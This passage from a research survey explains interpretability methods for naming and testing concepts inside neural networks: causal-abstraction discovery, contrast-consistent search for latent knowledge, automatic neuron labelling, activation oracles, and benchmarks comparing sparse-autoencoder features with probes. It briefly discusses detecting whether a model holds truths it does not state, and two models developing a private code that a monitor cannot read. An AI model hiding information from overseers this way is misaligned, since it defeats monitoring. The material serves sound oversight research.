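| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method clearly helps when concepts are correlated, which is where the theory predicts an advantage. On realistic text, it does little better than the best ordinary autoencoder, except on sycophancy. The difference on refusal is well within the variation between runs. Probes trained with labels do much better on the last two datasets.

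The experiments also depart from the proof's assumption that the code has one entry for each changing concept. For the language models, the researchers used as many entries as the activation has numbers. Making the code larger than the number of concepts lowered the correlation scores substantially. But it also made the directions better at predicting how the activations change when one concept changes, so a less faithful set of variables can evidently still contain useful directions.

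One such direction, learned from English and French words for occupations, also worked for household objects. Another made Gemma use more female pronouns after prompts about male-dominated jobs. Joshi and colleagues used no gender labels in training, but they chose and named this second direction by finding which entry in the code correlated most with the gender annotations of a set of biographies.

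### Learning the causal model from the wiring

Both of these methods find separate variables but don't show how one depends on another. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the whole high-level causal model, which researchers using distributed alignment search have to write themselves.

Their starting point is a table, A, of which neurons influence which others. They assume that the influence runs through a small number of hidden factors. In a network with six neurons, suppose factor F depends on neurons 1 and 2 and affects neurons 4 and 5, while factor G depends on neurons 2 and 3 and affects neurons 5 and 6. The table would be:

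| | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The task is to work backwards from this table to the factors. In symbols, we need two smaller tables, Q for the neurons that feed each factor and R for the neurons each factor affects, such that

A(i, j) = 1 exactly when some factor k has Q(i, k) = 1 and R(j, k) = 1

In general, many pairs of tables would work, but here neuron 1 feeds only F, so its row lists everything F affects. Neuron 4 depends only on F, so its column lists everything that feeds F. Neurons 3 and 6 do the same for G. Saulus and colleagues call such neurons anchors. The anchors don't have to be known in advance, because their rows and columns contain no smaller rows or columns. Neuron 2, for example, is not an anchor, because its row contains all the 1s in neuron 1's row plus another. The researchers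 prove that if every factor has an anchor on both sides, the factors are unique up to their numbering and form a causal abstraction of the neurons.

This determines how the factors are connected but not what values they take. A factor that is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones could equally be 0 for even and 1 for odd, as long as the later neurons' response to it is also reversed. Any one-to-one recoding works. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons, the only possible recodings are multiplying by a constant and adding another.

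The method learns the factors by fitting a model that predicts each neuron's value from the factors that affect it, maximising the probability of the observed activations. It also requires that no influence runs in a circle, that every factor has anchors, and that there are few connections. The researcher has to supply the number of factors. It is doubtful that a real network fits this picture, because a neuron usually has at least a weak connection to every neuron in the next layer. The table of influences can therefore have the required gaps only if we ignore weak influences.

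In simulations with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 planted factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true factors across the 13 setups where the theory allows a perfect score. This is less impressive than it looks because randomly rotating either the true or the learned factors, which mixes them together, still gave scores of 0.58 to 0.70 in six of these setups, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 for the unrotated learned factors. When every relationship was non-linear, the average fell to 0.63. The theory predicts a drop because the factors can then take any recoded form.

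Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. They gave the method the activations of all 96 hidden neurons and asked for three factors. A natural solution is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3, so they compared the factors with these concepts. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the average match was 0.72, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7.

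One factor had an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. That is good evidence for an intermediate variable, because a factor that only copied the network's answer would have a correlation of about 0.45 over all whole numbers. The evidence for divisibility by 3 is weak, with a match of 0.32 on the non-linear measure. The researchers note that the networks may use some other strategy there, but their comparison covered only concepts they had thought of. They have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes the answer in the expected way.

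### A direction that gives opposite answers to yes and no

A logical rule can replace assumptions about how concepts change. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, investigated whether a language model represents a statement as true even when it writes something false. Labels are a problem here because people can only label what they know, but a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values whatever the facts are.

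Their method, contrast-consistent search, completes each question in two ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises

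loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to one. The second penalizes the trivial solution of giving 0.5 to everything. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two values of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

If we swap the two values, so that p⁺ = 0.2 and p⁻ = 0.9, the loss is still 0.05. The probe can therefore sort the answers into two groups, but its output doesn't show which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy. They also outline a way to choose without the correct answers, using statements joined by "and".

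Across ten datasets and five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to lower the models' accuracy by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The unsupervised probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that it had found something closer to the knowledge stored in the model.

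### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the rule perfectly, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. For example, if p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the others, both terms of the loss are zero for every question, even though the probabilities do not depend on the answers.

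They also proved that imperfect probes have the same problem. If we slightly correct the loss so that it treats values near 0 and near 1 alike, we can replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ for any set of questions without changing the loss. By choosing the right set, we can make the probe predict any property we like.

The proofs allow any function from questions to probabilities. A linear probe can represent far fewer, and training might still favour truth among those. Farquhar and colleagues tested what the probe learns in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They asked the model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both versions of each prompt. The probe's accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. They trained the probe 50 times, changing only the random starting values, and in many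 of these runs it predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

A more realistic prompt included the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, but it showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

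Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong name for what these probes found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature for whether two words in the prompt match would give the same results on every prompt in the experiment. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the version ending in "positive" contains a match and the version ending in "negative" does not. If she thinks it is negative, the reverse is true.

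In another test, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies, but did not state her answer to the question. Nearly half of the probes predicted her wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics well. Principal component analysis and K-means, applied to the same pairs of activations, mostly gave the correct topic.

In general, though, contrast-consistent search agreed with principal component analysis, which ignores the logical rule, more than their accuracies alone would explain. An earlier analysis that Farquhar and colleagues cite found principal component analysis 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search in the original experiments. The method's results therefore seem to come mostly from the paired prompts. The probe learns whichever difference between the paired prompts is most prominent, which is sometimes truth or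 something close to it.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the one between "Yes" and "No", and that the original method relied on the implicit assumption that the next most prominent difference was knowledge. It proposes also removing other prominent but irrelevant features from the activations before the search.

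Adding more rules of logic might exclude bananas and sheds, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would isolate what the model knows. A language model has to predict text by people with different beliefs, so it probably represents what political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe. Any reasonably coherent set of beliefs obeys the same rules as knowledge, so researchers cannot use the rules to determine whose beliefs a feature represents. Burns has suggested that there may be only a few features that obey the rules, in which case researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

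## Naming what an unlabelled method has found

Methods that work without labels return units without names. A language model usually supplies the names, and these need checking too.

### Describe, predict, compare

The standard procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. This is automatic interpretation, and it has four steps:

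1. Run the network on a large collection of text and keep the passages on which the unit is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, along with the unit's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a language model only the description and some further passages, and ask it to predict the unit's activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

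The score is the correlation between the two:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A perfect score is 1. Suppose a unit's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 55 ÷ √(43 × 75) = 0.97. Strong activations dominate the score, so it is high even though the description missed one of the two tokens that activated the unit.

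OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

### A high score for a poor label

Suppose a unit's strongest passages all mention a day of the week, so the language model calls it "days of the week". Over 100,000 passages, the counts might look like this:

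| Unit's activation | Passages | Mention a day of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 400 | 250 |
| Weak | 500 | 50 |
| None | 99,000 | 400 |

The label fits every strong passage. But the unit is active on only 400 of the 800 passages that mention a day, so the label's precision is 400 ÷ 800 = 0.50. The label covers 400 of the 1,000 passages on which the unit is active, so its recall is 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.40.

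Bills and colleagues' score would probably miss this. It was based on ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. In the example, the label is wrong for 150 + 450 + 400 = 1,000 passages, or 1% of the total, so the chance that five random passages contain no error is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for 300 of the neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They looked for passages where the label applied but the neuron was off by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence. They looked for passages where the neuron was active but the label didn't apply by searching a large text collection for tokens that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. One neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days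 of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These labels matched the neurons' activations better than randomly reassigned labels, which almost never matched. However, they came from the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, and within this group higher scores were not associated with better precision and recall.

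Newer procedures therefore sample the whole range of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describing model up to ten of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and five from each quarter of the range. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's. The tests use separate articles and include difficult passages, on which a similar feature is active but the described feature is not. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the scoring model sort documents by how strongly they activate the feature, so a label that fits only the top documents scores poorly.

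### Passing the test without reading the label

In many current tests, the scoring model answers yes or no instead of giving a number. In one such test, fuzzing, the model receives a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. The feature is active on the marked tokens in some passages and inactive throughout the others.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that active passages can be told from inactive ones by the number of marked tokens. On Neuronpedia, a public database of features, the software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. A simple rule given the number of marks in inactive passages, but not the label, was 96.9% accurate on 500 GPT-2 features. The language models given the labels were 83.8% accurate.

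The language models do not seem to have exploited this. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the score of the model he tested hardly changed. He also did not find that such flaws change how features rank. But 83.8% is not evidence for the labels if a rule that ignores them does better. Chen also notes earlier findings that dictionaries for networks with random weights can score close to dictionaries for trained networks.

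Chen also ran a test without these clues, cutting passages at random points in natural text. A scoring model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations of 49 features. When he shuffled the labels among the features, the correlation dropped to 0.013. The labels therefore contain information about the features, but they leave most of the variation in activations unexplained.

### Where the words come from

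The describing model chooses its words from what it already knows, using examples and a prompt supplied by a researcher. Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT neuron seemed to represent something different in each text collection, which shows how much the examples matter. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, measured such effects for image features. They had GPT-4.1 name features from example images, then used each name to predict which new images would activate the feature. They scored these predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall. Random guessing gives about 50%.

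| Choice | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 48.2% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| 24 examples | 60.9% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Examples combined into two grids | 59.9% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| Examples as separate images | 56.1% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Only the strongest examples | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Examples above the median activation | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |

More examples helped in every case, but the best layout and activation range depended on the images. The strongest examples worked well for synthetic faces and badly for real images, where they are often outliers. For instance, one feature for pale tissue staining may respond most strongly to an empty slide, because it is also pale. A model shown several empty slides is unlikely to name the feature as staining.

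The pipeline does much better when a unit closely matches a familiar concept. Meissen and colleagues trained probes for known facial attributes, hid the attributes' names, and had the pipeline name the probes' directions. Its names scored 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the true names.

The prompt limits what a label can express, commonly by asking for a single sentence or at most twenty words. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things then gets a label that either names one of them or is vague enough to cover them all. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that some neurons might represent concepts for which people have no word. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues give the example "mentions of pizza and related food items" and ask whether this means all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza, which someone must decide before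 the label's precision can be calculated. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) prompts a language model to be wary of vague labels such as "things" and "important words", which makes the remaining labels more specific but also removes features that have no short description.

### What activates a unit and what the unit does

All of these scores test input-side descriptions, which predict what text activates a unit. An output-side description predicts how the unit changes the network's output, and the two descriptions can differ. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help to count sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate input-side label in both cases. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates features that predict sentiment from those that can steer it and those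 the model uses in its own sentiment decisions, because each role needs a different test.

Huang and colleagues tested the output side with interchange interventions. If a group of neurons represents years, then replacing their values on the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers used similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and swapped a growing share of the neurons in each layer, starting with those whose GPT-4 descriptions best fitted the concept.

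Except for numbers, choosing neurons by description worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The layer therefore contained neurons that mattered for the concept, and choosing by description missed them. But the effective groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as its label predicted.

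Researchers can also label a unit by its effect on the output, by raising the unit's value and describing how the generated text changes. Feldhus and Kopf list several studies that evaluate descriptions this way. Such a label would have avoided the mistake with the "AI self-disclaimer" unit, whose name fitted its top examples but not the effect of steering it. A label based on a unit's effect could still be a poor guide to when the unit is active.

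### Can people name features?

If language models struggle with these labels, the models may be describing the features poorly, or the features may not have clear names. Studies with people help to separate these explanations. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed 377 participants features from sparse autoencoders for six image models. For each feature, participants saw one synthetic and nine natural images that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it responds. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image, and others described the feature in their own words.

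Earlier studies had used an easier task, in which participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues repeated this task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal very little about what the unit responds to. Participants still picked the right image 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could rule out an answer by seeing what the unit does not respond to, without knowing what it does respond to.

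In the new study, clicks scored between 71 and 86 for the six models, where 50 is chance. The researchers used CLIP to rate how well each written description matched the nine images. The median similarity was between 0.253 and 0.274, compared with 0.19 for descriptions of unrelated features and 0.35 for the best matches. People can therefore say something accurate about many features. However, this measure uses the same strongly activating images that participants saw, so it cannot detect a description that fails on images that activate the feature less strongly.

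Participants' confidence in a name was a poor guide to its quality. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but their descriptions of these features agreed least. Features from ViT-B, a standard network trained with class labels, got slightly lower confidence (3.61) and the highest agreement.

### Choosing names first, or auditing them afterwards

A method can avoid unnamed features by choosing the names before it learns the units. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) does this by fixing the codes in the equation activations ≈ codes × dictionary, where other methods learn both parts. A language model proposes 25 concepts for each class of images, such as "pointy ears" for cats. The method then draws a small red circle at different positions in an image, one at a time, and uses CLIP to measure how well each version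 matches "a photo of pointy ears". These measurements become the codes, and the method learns only the dictionary, which is the set of directions that best rebuild the network's activations from the codes.

Akash and colleagues tested the directions by adding concepts back to see how well the network's prediction recovered, and by removing them to see how much it worsened. On ImageNet, the named concepts scored 0.973 for adding and 0.902 for removing. FACE, the best method that leaves its concepts unnamed, scored 0.952 and 0.939. Named concepts can thus affect the prediction about as much as unnamed ones. When the method was allowed to learn the codes too, the score for removal dropped sharply, so the CLIP measurements influence which directions it finds.

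These tests do not check the names, though. If someone swapped "pointy ears" and "whiskers" after CLIP had made its measurements, the directions and both scores would not change. The link between a name and its direction depends on CLIP locating the named feature correctly.

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach small modules to several layers of a language model and train them, without concept labels, to compute a set of concept values, from which a classifier makes its prediction. After training, two language models propose names for the concepts based on typical phrases and examples, and a third chooses between them.

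For the audit, the researchers drew 100 names from each of three tasks. In three separate passes, language models judged whether each name was supported by the evidence, coherent and specific, without seeing the task's labels. Of the names, 65.0% were fully accepted in at least two passes. One rejected name was "Politics", given to a unit whose evidence was mostly about sport and injuries, such as "Champions League" and "knee". Another, "Rock Beats", came from phrases at the opposite end of its unit's range. Because the models judged each name against the phrases and examples collected for it, acceptance does not guarantee good precision or recall on new text.

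Ranjbar and colleagues tested separately whether the classifier uses the units. On an emotion task, setting the ten most influential values to zero lowered the probability of the chosen label by 0.283, compared with 0.001 for ten random values. The drop was larger, 0.371, in a control model trained without the extra terms that encourage distinct concepts. A large effect therefore does not indicate that a unit is easy to name, or vice versa.

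### Models that put activations into words

Some newer systems turn an activation directly into text, without collecting examples for each unit. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model on activations paired with questions and written answers about them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes activation oracles as the same idea with a larger mix of training tasks. An oracle can answer open questions about an activation, such as which topic it represents. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, and it receives activations in its prompt where words would normally go. Its labels are partly imported, because it learns what to say about an activation from the written answers.

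Natural language autoencoders do not need reference descriptions to train on. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The first model's reward rises as the squared error of the reconstruction falls. This works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) starts both models from Qwen3-8B and trains them on its activations at layer 24. The reward alone does not require words to keep their usual meaning, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. It also doesn't penalise a false statement that helps the reconstruction.

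The describer's own knowledge can also cause errors. Suppose an activation represents only the name Marie Curie. The description "a physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" is true of Curie, but the describer may have added the prizes from its own knowledge. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists this as one possible reason why descriptions contain plausible details that the activation does not support. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which descriptions often reflected the describer's knowledge instead of that of the model under study.

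Li and colleagues also showed that existing benchmarks can be solved from the conversation alone. This makes it hard to say how accurate these systems are, because a describer could guess the text and work out the answer from it. A better test asks about something the model knows but the text does not state. One option is a secret taught to the model by fine-tuning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages. A model may use clues to the writer's native language to predict the next word, although probably nobody trained it to point them out. As a check, the researchers ask Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language in 32 different ways, giving it either the essay or descriptions of a few activations. If it could answer just as well from the essay, the descriptions would have revealed nothing hidden.

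*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares oracles and autoencoders on the same activations. Readers were somewhat worse at picking the true account of the model's state from an oracle's answer than from an autoencoder's description. The two sets of answers shared only a minority of concepts, so at least one of the systems must be leaving out a good deal. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* found that an oracle's stated confidence has almost no relation to whether its answer is correct, so it is little help in spotting errors.

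### When a name carries over

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, ask what must be true for a person's word to fit a network's variable. They imagine giving the person a set of knobs, one for each concept they understand, and a display of the network's units. Turning a knob changes that concept in the input and nothing else. If the person can work out from the display which unit belongs to which knob, they can give both the same name. In symbols, a unit M must satisfy

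M = μ(G, N)

where G is a single concept, N is random noise unrelated to the other concepts, and μ is a function that meets two conditions. As long as G stays fixed, changing any other concept must leave M unchanged. And as G increases, M must on average always rise or always fall.

Take politeness, z1, and technicality, z2, as the person's concepts, each with an average of zero:

| Unit's value | When only technicality changes | When politeness rises | Does "politeness" carry over? |
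|---|---|---|---|
| 3z1 + 1 | stays the same | rises | yes |
| −z1 | stays the same | falls | yes, in reverse |
| z1 + z2 | changes | rises | no |
| z1² | stays the same | falls, then rises | no |

The last unit depends on politeness alone, but a value of 4 could mean very polite (2) or very rude (−2). This is why Marconato and colleagues think it is not enough for each unit to depend on one concept. Methods that recover variables up to order and scale meet both conditions if people can understand the true variables. Even then, someone has to vary each recovered variable to find out which concept to name it after.

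Real units often violate the first condition. For example, Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" feature did not activate on "short", so changing a word while keeping its first letter could switch the feature off. The answer also depends on who is asking, because a doctor may have a knob for "intraepithelial" that a patient lacks. The knobs change only the input, so the condition covers what activates a unit but not what the unit does to the output.

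Automatic interpretation relies on examples that usually differ in many ways at once. If polite texts also tend to be technical, a describer can easily pick the wrong concept. Meissen and colleagues tried to solve this by generating pairs of images that would ideally differ only in the concept. They raised or lowered a feature's value in an image's activation and had another model generate an image from each version. For synthetic faces, using these pairs instead of random images for contrast raised the labels' score from 65.9% to 67.2%, probably because it is clear what a face looks like with and without glasses. For satellite images, the score fell from 69.6% to 65.2%. Many of the concepts there fill the whole picture, and it is hard to say what an image of open water should show without the water.

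## How given and discovered concepts compare on the same tasks

Once a discovered feature has a name, researchers can use it as they would a concept they chose in advance, to detect the concept in a text or steer a model towards it. In 2025, two large comparisons found that features from sparse autoencoders did both tasks worse than simple alternatives. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

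Peng and colleagues argue that these comparisons cover tasks that start with a known concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, but omit tasks where the concept is the answer, such as finding what makes people click on a headline. In their view, sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones.

They give two reasons for the weakness. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain more information about dogs than the activations do, and in practice they contain less. For steering, the main alternative is asking the model to mention dogs, and developers train chat models to follow such requests.

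Part of this argument is true by definition, because a method that must be given a concept can't discover one. We still need evidence to determine how large the gap is on known concepts, what causes it, and whether sparse autoencoders work better than other ways of searching for unknown ones.

### Predicting 113 known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation at the last token. As baselines, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on these activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They then trained a logistic regression on only the 16 or 128 sparse-autoencoder features whose average values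 differed most between positive and negative examples.

Each classifier's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

With so many tasks, some sparse-autoencoder probe will beat the baselines on at least one by luck. The researchers therefore compared two imaginary practitioners, one who could choose among five baselines and one who could also choose a sparse-autoencoder probe. For each task, both picked the method that did best on validation data and were scored on separate test data. The practitioner with the extra option chose the sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and had a slightly lower average score.

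Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on average, sparse autoencoders didn't help classifiers trained on scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled data. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped. Sparse features might have been more useful in these settings, since a few meaningful features leave a classifier less room to learn chance patterns in the training set.

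They also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not activate on the French phrase. The label "living room" was therefore too broad, because the feature responds mainly to the English words.

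A weak baseline can make sparse-autoencoder probes look more competitive than they are. On 60 of the datasets, the researchers compared probes that used every token in a text with a baseline that used only the last one, and the probes outperformed the baseline 19.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the baseline a good way to use every token too, that fell to 8.7%.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

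In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models, drawing them from the published labels of sparse-autoencoder features. This ought to favour sparse autoencoders, because every concept already had a feature that supposedly stood for it. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages expressing each concept, and the test also included passages that use a related word in a different sense. Methods that learn from labelled examples had 144 per concept.

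For steering, each method tried to make the model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score counts as 0, so a method gains nothing by repeating the concept until the answer falls apart. These are averages over the four layers:

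| Method | Labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labels | only to choose it | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | yes | 0.914 | not applicable |
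| Autoencoder feature with its published label | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two autoencoder rows show that most of the detection gap comes from choosing features by their published labels. For the upper row, the researchers instead picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, which closed 90% of the distance between the published feature and the difference of averages. The dictionary usually contained a feature that detects the concept, but the published label pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the labels, which automatic interpretation tends to write at the level of individual words.

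However, better detection did not lead to better steering. The feature chosen with labels steered slightly worse than the published one, and the linear probe, which was among the best detectors, steered worse than both. Starting from a known concept therefore does not guarantee success, even when the task is to steer with that concept.

The detection scores are also weak evidence of how Gemma represents these concepts. A method that only counts words scored 0.914 without using any activations, probably because a language model wrote the positive passages in a predictable vocabulary.

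### A head start for methods trained on the test's labels

Suppose a dataset labels wolves as dogs, while a feature inside the network activates only on dogs. A probe trained on the dataset learns to include wolves, so it scores higher than the feature, even if the network itself distinguishes the two animals. The probe is better for someone who needs a detector that follows the dataset's definition. But if the goal is to find out which distinctions the network makes, the comparison unfairly favors the probe, because it was trained on the same labeling used to score both methods.

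Causal benchmarks have the same bias. *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, an ideal intervention might make a model place Paris in Italy but still say that Parisians speak French. Of the five families of methods compared on Llama2-7B, the best was a version of distributed alignment search trained both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the rest. That method is therefore trained to do what the benchmark measures, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations.

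The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (2025), has a track in which methods must locate the variables of a given causal model. Distributed alignment search performed best there too, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. The second result is more damaging for sparse autoencoders, because neurons, unlike distributed alignment search, are not trained to match the given variables.

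Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified the attributes that matter for this task, which are the two names and their order. They used these attributes to build a labelled dictionary and measure how much control over the answer a dictionary could achieve. Sparse autoencoders found interpretable features for the task, but these gave less control over the answer. The labelled dictionary made it possible to tell whether this shortfall came from the autoencoders or from the task being too hard for any dictionary.

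### Choosing features by what they do

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) suspected that much of the steering gap comes from choosing features by the text that activates them instead of by their effect on the output.

They first listed the 20 tokens that ranked highest when each feature's direction was projected directly onto the model's vocabulary. They then amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the highest-ranked of these tokens rose in the model's predictions, which they call the output score. One feature activated strongly on "primary" but had an output score near zero, and amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school". Another feature's top tokens were words for hair, although different words activated it. Its output score was 0.81, and amplifying it produced a readable sentence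 about a girl with messy hair.

The researchers then steered with AxBench's pairs of concepts and features, but dropped the features with low output scores:

| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
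| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

This is a large improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it. In layer 31, three quarters of the gain had already appeared when Arad and colleagues reran the test without the filter. They attribute that gain to different instructions or an unstable language-model judge. They did not rerun the rival methods, which might also have improved. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the rival methods were tested on all the concepts.

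In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also replaced the labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and tested how well each feature's activity predicts each tag. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as AxBench reports for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. It still scored lower than prompting overall, but the difference mostly disappeared on the concept rating alone.

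The output score contributed little here, so most of the improvement came from matching features to tags. The matching improved the choice of features as well as their names, since the selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even with their old published labels. However, the comparison with LoRA favours this procedure because the procedure picks the concepts along with the features. Someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept may find that it isn't among the 50.

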